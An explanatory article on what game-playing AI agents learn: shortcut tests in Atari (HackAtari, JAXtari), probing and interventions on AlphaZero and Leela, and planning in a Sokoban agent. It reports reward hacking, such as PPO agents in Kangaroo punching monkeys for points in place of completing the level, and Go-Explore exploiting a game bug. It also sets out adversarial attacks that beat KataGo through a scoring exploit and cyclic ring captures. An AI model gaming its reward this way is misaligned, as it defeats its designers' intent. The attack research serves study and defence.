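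The study did not include R2D2, MuZero or Agent57, so its results don't show how the agents with the highest Atari scores would have done. MuZero's learned model might not help much, since it would have learned from games in which the cars always moved. Agent57 might have been more robust than DQN because it trained on far more varied play, but neither guess has been tested.

### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

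Agents can score low on an altered game for reasons other than a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while PPO's fell from 13,525 to 0 and DQN's from 9,669 to 19.

The earlier study of SCoBots had found that agents trained with PPO tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earned more points in total than climbing to the joey. They achieved high scores without completing a level. When the monkeys were removed, the agents lost their usual source of points, and they had not learned to climb.

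In that earlier study, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on distance to the joey, and the SCoBots trained with it completed the level. The learning method was still PPO, so the original behaviour came from the reward and not from an inability to learn the route.

The agents did what their training rewarded rather than what the game's designers intended. Go-Explore similarly exploited a bug in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong, the training rewarded the result the designers intended, but the agent's method of achieving it had a weakness.

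### Whether anyone asked the agents to generalise

These agents each trained on one fixed game and were never rewarded for coping with a different one. In normal Pong, following the opponent's paddle works about as well as following the ball, so training doesn't favour following the ball. People start with years of experience of balls and cars, so they know that a parked car is harmless, but a Freeway agent has never encountered one.

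This is a good defence of the training methods, because a drop on an altered game is not evidence that the agent played the original badly. But it does not make the explanations of the agent's play correct. If an agent had returned the ball by watching only the ball, freezing the opponent would have made little difference. The tests therefore show what a high score depended on and which descriptions of the agent's play were too generous. They also bear on the claim that DQN had learned to generalise from past experience to new situations, an ability its developers had emphasised in 2015.

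A drop in score does not by itself identify the cue an agent relied on. HackAtari also tested a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, this time at the edge of the screen. PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11, the reverse of the result in the table. The agents evidently had no general rule about stationary cars, but it is unclear what each was responding to.

Researchers already knew that DQN's skills were narrow. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested DQN agents on other modes of the games they had learned. These modes, which Atari cartridges often include, change a game's features or difficulty. The agents' skills did not carry over to the more complex versions. The HackAtari researchers used easier versions because they consider failure on a harder game weaker evidence of shortcuts, since people also do worse when a game gets harder.

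Scores on game versions that are easier for people can also be hard to interpret. In HackAtari's version of River Raid, the player can shoot only at obstacles that are impossible to avoid, and earns points by dodging enemies instead. DQN's score fell from 14,030 in the original game to 757, while the human score rose from 2,407 to 13,223. Because this version also changed how players earn points, DQN's lower score does not show that it had misunderstood the original.

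### The 2026 follow-up

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules and images directly, without having to find the right values in the console's memory. Delfosse and two others on the team had also worked on the HackAtari study, so this is not an independent check.

PPO agents trained on 15 of these games and tested on altered versions lost points on most of the changes, including simplifications and new images that left the rules alone, and rarely improved. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts as in the original games, which suggests that the shortcuts do not depend on quirks of the old emulator. But these agents trained for only 10 million decisions and without sticky actions, so they may have relied more on memorised play than the agents in the 2025 study.

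Delfosse and colleagues concede that some changes to a game alter its goal, difficulty or best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to the images, the rules and the rewards separately. For example, one version of Asteroids penalises shooting. An agent that has learned to shoot asteroids will do badly in that version, but it could not have learned about the new penalty from its training.

The rewritten games also run much faster. PPO can train for 100 million decisions in under an hour on a single graphics processor. This makes it practical to train an agent on many altered versions of a game, so that it can't score well by relying on a shortcut that works in only one of them. Delfosse and colleagues propose such training as a remedy but do not report trying it.

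## What networks of the AlphaZero kind know, and whether they look ahead

Researchers have mostly studied chess and Go networks by examining their internal activity, rather than by altering the game to see what the play depends on. They try to read familiar ideas from this activity, and sometimes change it to see whether the network chooses a different move. Most of this work is on chess. It covers what AlphaZero's network learned about the game and whether a similar network works out future moves when it plays without tree search.

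### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

Strong players thought that AlphaZero valued active pieces and attacks on the king. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in its network with probes. For each position, a layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

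$$\hat c = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the layer's activity, $w$ is the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\hat c$ is the probe's estimate of the concept. The true value comes from a hand-written program, such as the part of Stockfish 8 that scores how freely the pieces can move. The researchers fitted the weights on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They also pushed most of the weights to zero to limit how much the probe itself could calculate. Accuracy is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

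They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in a million steps of training. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but probes could read many human concepts from its network, often much better than from the board alone. Accuracy for Stockfish's overall score of a position was very low before step 16,000, but by step 64,000 it was above 0.75 from the tenth block on. Many other concepts became easier to read from about step 32,000.

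Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately in later blocks. The network therefore computes some consequences of the opponent's moves before any search begins. The probes detected several pawn concepts poorly, but this may be a limitation of the probes, because a probe with few non-zero weights does badly at features that can appear all over the board.

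The probe's errors included 12 positions where it favoured White far more than Stockfish's score did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish accounts for such captures through search, so its score for a single position doesn't need to include them.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts. Material began to help with the prediction at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the weights for the pieces were close to the values chess teachers use. These results fit the players' impression that AlphaZero bases its evaluations on more than material, but they show only that the evaluations rise and fall with these concepts.

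Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw the measurements, and he found a similar order. The version from step 16,000 lost material in complicated exchanges. Later versions improved most at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

Kramnik also thought AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers had the versions play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. If positional skill had come later, AlphaZero should have gained more in the quiet openings than in the sharp ones during the second period, but it gained less.

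### How its openings developed

AlphaZero adopted standard openings quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. It began with no preference among White's 20 possible first moves, and after a million steps its preferences were about as spread out as an even choice among seven or eight. Human players instead broadened their choices over time. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn, but by the end of the twentieth century top players' first moves were as varied as an even choice among three or four. The comparison is rough because AlphaZero's training deliberately adds randomness to its early moves.

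Separate training runs could also settle on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Two runs gave a probability of about 90% to the Berlin defence, a knight move, and two others gave nearly as much to the older pawn move. According to chess theory, the two replies are about equally good. A trained network's strong preference can therefore be partly an accident of its training run. The same may be true of the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to favour.

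### Having a concept and using it

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. The probe may have found something that accompanies the concept, or the network may contain the information without using it. McGrath and colleagues explain that it's hard to settle this by editing the board, because one edit can change two concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

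At about the same time, Forde, Lovering and colleagues studied AlphaZero in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. They examined whether the agent used concepts as well as whether its network contained them. A behavioural test of use gives the agent positions where a concept determines the right move and checks whether the agent plays that move. An agent can fail this test even if a probe finds the concept in its network.

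Researchers can also test whether a network uses a concept by changing its activity directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions in AlphaZero's activity that corresponded to known strategic themes, then pushed the activity along each direction while the network chose moves in puzzles on that theme. With a suitable push, the network solved more puzzles, and it improved most with the directions that represented their themes most accurately. At least some of these concepts therefore influence its choice of move.

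### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Ordinary probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same project, aimed to find ideas that were missing from human games and teach them to people.

The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it favoured and several worse ones. The researchers then looked for a vector $v$, a direction in the network's activity, that satisfied

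$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^+$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the favoured line and $z_t^-$ is the activity after $t$ moves of a worse one. The vector represents something that the favoured line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method prefers vectors with few non-zero weights.

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.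 This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter kept a concept only if it fitted the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. It removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both. Both sets of patterns came from AlphaZero's own network, so a concept could count as "novel" even if some players already knew the idea.

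Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part as students. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. After solving them, they studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous:

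| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. This puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fair evidence of improvement.

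It's less clear what the players learned. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the players may have learned a particular concept, or only that the answers in this test tended to be surprising. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it's less likely for players of this level, who look for unobvious moves all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

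It can be hard to say what is new about a concept, as one puzzle shows. A grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Provoking a weakness is an old idea. The researchers thought the new part was a queen sacrifice several moves later, which worked only because of that weakness. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four.

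In one failure reported in the 2023 version, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a much larger but less controlled test of whether people can learn from such programs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

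Other things also changed in those years, so the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement is a comparison by Shin and colleagues. It found that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

In a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, Shin and colleagues found that after the arrival of these programs, more novel play was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a marked increase in new opening ideas in human games from 2018 to 2021.

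Some of this may be copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a test in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The human moves matched the program's choices more often in later games, with a steep rise after 2017. A move that is new to the human record can still be copied from a program. If a program also rates the moves, a player who memorises the openings it rates highly will score better without necessarily understanding them.

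### Future moves inside Leela's network

AlphaGo and AlphaZero search before every move, so all their foresight could come from the search tree. Outside researchers can check whether the network also looks ahead by itself by studying Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the AlphaZero kind. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network trained on an earlier network's search results. Without search, the network is rated over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

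The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

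To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that strongly affected this network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They ran the network on both boards, copied its activity at a single square from the altered board into the run on the original, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that move.

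Copying the activity at the square of White's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, from h4 to g6 in the example. They set to zero the number that controls this connection, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

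Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Blocking the matching heads from using information at the future square, so that the network could not compute a rook's moves from there, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

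The interventions changed the network's choice, so they are much stronger evidence than a probe alone. The evidence applies to difficult tactical puzzles, mostly ones with a sacrifice. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not work out the exact procedure it follows.

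The earlier tests also covered only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to longer lines and found traces of the seventh move, counting each side's turn as a move, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. A probe's accuracy that far ahead was low, but better than on an untrained network.

Cruz also examined 609 positions where the network gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line, as expected if it were comparing the two. But the network handled different patterns of moves differently, and one important head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. When the opponent's reply was on a separate square, that square had no significant direct effect, although probes could find information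 about it. Cruz says the results can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks, so outside researchers cannot repeat these tests on move 37. Leela's network learned from search results, whereas the network that proposed AlphaGo's moves, at least in the version described in *Nature*, learned to imitate people. Even if AlphaGo's network did look ahead somewhat, the tests on Leela found a faint trace of the seventh move in a forced line of chess, which is far less than foreseeing how a stone will be used a hundred moves later.

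### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that looking ahead does not guarantee the right move. They studied the same Leela network and checked which move it would choose if it stopped computing after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen under the same selection rules.

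In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that evaluates positions correctly rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. They think the network forgets the solutions because its late layers favour safe play, which is usually wise but wrong in these positions. To test this, they altered the activity just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

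With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles often reward aggressive play, so a shift towards it would help with many of them anyway. The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but doesn't establish how the network overrides its look-ahead.

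The last layer does much more good than harm. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers, the complete network was almost 600 Elo points stronger than the version without the last layer. Leela's training method doesn't reward the network's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on them, the winning move received 93% of the visits on average. Search can therefore correct the network during a game, much as AlphaGo's search settled on move 37 even though the policy network had given that move a tiny prior probability.

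### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Leela's network learned from the results of tree search, so its look-ahead may be a compressed form of that search. A network trained only on rewards has no search results to learn from. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

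Like R2D2, this agent has a recurrent memory, which it updates three times before each action. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Probes that used the agent's memory did far better than probes that used only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the stored plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

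In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found where a similar agent stores its plan. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid over the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. They counted 59 channels that store parts of a route. Erasing what these had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%.

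By rewriting the channels for box and agent movements, researchers made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 88% of attempts. This is more specific evidence than Jenner and colleagues had for Leela, where most interventions only made the correct move less likely.

The agent builds its routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. The weights that extend a route encode how each push changes a box's position, so the agent has learned part of a model of the game even though its training method is called model-free.

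The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues took the weights that extend its routes and multiplied them by 1.4. This kept longer routes stable, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level.

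## Simple attacks that beat superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2026

To find out what Go programs had failed to learn, researchers trained opponents solely to beat one particular program. They used KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

KataGo uses AlphaZero's method of self-play and tree search, with a few additions. For example, its network also predicts which player will end up owning each point, which speeds up learning, and its input marks stones that a ladder could capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that by 2022 KataGo played like a weak professional without search, and that it played better than any person when it used more than 128 simulations per move.

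### Training an opponent for one program

For that paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker in games against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker started with random weights and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker also used a tree search. AlphaZero's search uses a single network to propose moves for both sides, while the attacker's search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

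A random player loses every game to KataGo and learns little from losing. The attacker therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Later stages also gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules that KataGo used, under which a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not avoid capture. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them, and the attacker then passed too, ending the game while it had the higher score. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way.

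The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness.

### The ring

In the cyclic attack, the attacker first forms a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo fails to defend in time. When the last of these points is filled, the attacker captures the whole ring, and the loss is usually too large for KataGo to recover from.

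For most of such a game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning is above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed high for several moves after its mistaken reply to Lee Sedol's move 78, but an opponent can produce KataGo's error repeatedly.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional, the attacker won 95.7% of games, or 97.3% if KataGo played without the rule about passing. The attacker won 41 of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 36 of 50 when it ran ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

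Search therefore helps, but slowly, probably because it relies on the same value network that makes the error. Until a simulation reaches the capture itself, the network rates most of the positions along the way as won.

The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place every player on a single scale, and so predict that the attacker would almost never beat KataGo.

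Training the attacker took substantial computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, but people can learn the method from its games. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the Go server KGS, and even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

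Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It loses to amateurs, so it should have won none. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, cyclic attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Tony Wang and colleagues looked for where the error arises by comparing the network's activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. A version of KataGo that had since trained on ring positions differed from the original in much the same channels. These channels are probably involved in the blunder, but the comparison doesn't show what they calculate.

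Wu suggested that the convolutional layers had learned a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, and that this rule fails for large groups. A ring might be particularly hard for such a rule because information passed from stone to stone eventually returns to where it started.

The other explanation is self-play. Theorists have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program practises against a near copy of itself. If neither side has learned to capture a ring, building one never loses a game, and the value network gets no evidence that rings are dangerous. Tesauro had seen much the same danger for self-taught programs in games without dice. Random noise like AlphaGo Zero's helps little, because the ring attack needs a long series of moves that look bad until the end, and noise will rarely produce one.

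An earlier experiment also found exploitable weaknesses in a program other than KataGo. Timbers and colleagues, whose results Tony Wang and colleagues cite, trained an opponent against a reproduction of AlphaZero made with DeepMind's original code. The opponent won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

### Three attempts at a defence

If KataGo loses because it has seen too few rings, training it on more of them should help. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the newer networks, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

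*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536, the second figure coming from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Wu then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. A different attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations. Because the two attackers were different, the increase from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo had become worse.

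The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to an attack without rings, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a place where it then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule makes illegal, but the rule very rarely determines which move is best, so training probably did little to teach the network when it matters.

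For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The attacker from the last round, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

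An attacker that had taken no part in the arms race won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. It used less than 5% of the computation spent on KataGo. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo considerably harder to beat for an attacker with a small budget.

Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation with the third defence, a Go program that used a transformer in place of convolutional layers and trained only on games against itself. It won two of three games against professionals and, by their estimate, reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 simulations. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games when it used 65,536 simulations. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 simulations.

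| Program | Attacker | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
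| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer lost too, so the weakness does not require convolutional layers, which makes self-play the more likely cause. Architecture may still matter. Tseng and colleagues mention a network combining convolutional layers with transformer blocks that misjudged fewer ring positions, though it was still vulnerable, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

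The failed defences also show how narrowly the networks learn. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but attacks still succeeded by varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these differences as slight and find the right defence about equally easy each time. KataGo had apparently not learned the general fact that a ring can be captured like any other group.

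Defending against each fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took much more. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose generating varied attacks faster, or training with a population of different opponents. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone is attacking it.

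### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Volunteers have run KataGo's self-play training on their own computers since November 2020 and have contributed over 95 million games, according to KataGo's training site. The site added a strong new network in April 2026.

Two changes in the release notes for KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) could be relevant to the problem. One, added in October 2025, is an optional memory for people who use KataGo to analyse games. If a user follows a line of play until the program finds a good move it had missed, the program can use that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps with a blind spot that someone has already found, but it does not change the network.

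KataGo's May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers, and the project released transformer networks that summer. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted them, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Ordinary games contain few rings, so making fewer mistakes in them is little evidence that a network is safe against an opponent who builds one on purpose. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it is unclear how the newest networks would do against a newly trained attacker.

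### Does it matter for normal play?

People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Tony Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. This supports the view that such positions are too rare to matter in normal play. A professional who uses KataGo to study an opening will almost never run into the problem.

A match in July 2026 shows how strong KataGo remains against normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts this advantage at about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours.

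Shin won that game by playing a long standard opening sequence to reduce the open space, then protecting his lead. The deciding game was mainly a contest for territory, without fierce fighting, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. The best human player, playing ordinary Go, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, whereas Pelrine had used the ring to beat an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

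Rings are thus rare because of how KataGo's usual opponents play, and that rarity no longer protects KataGo once an opponent knows the method. KataGo's rating is a good guide to its results against people who play normally, but not to its judgement in positions that self-play seldom reaches. The attacks show that its judgement in those positions can be worse than a beginner's.

The attacker had the advantage of unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed. A person who lost a large ring would be more careful in the next game. But this doesn't excuse the mistake, because amateurs beat the same attacker, and Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against it.
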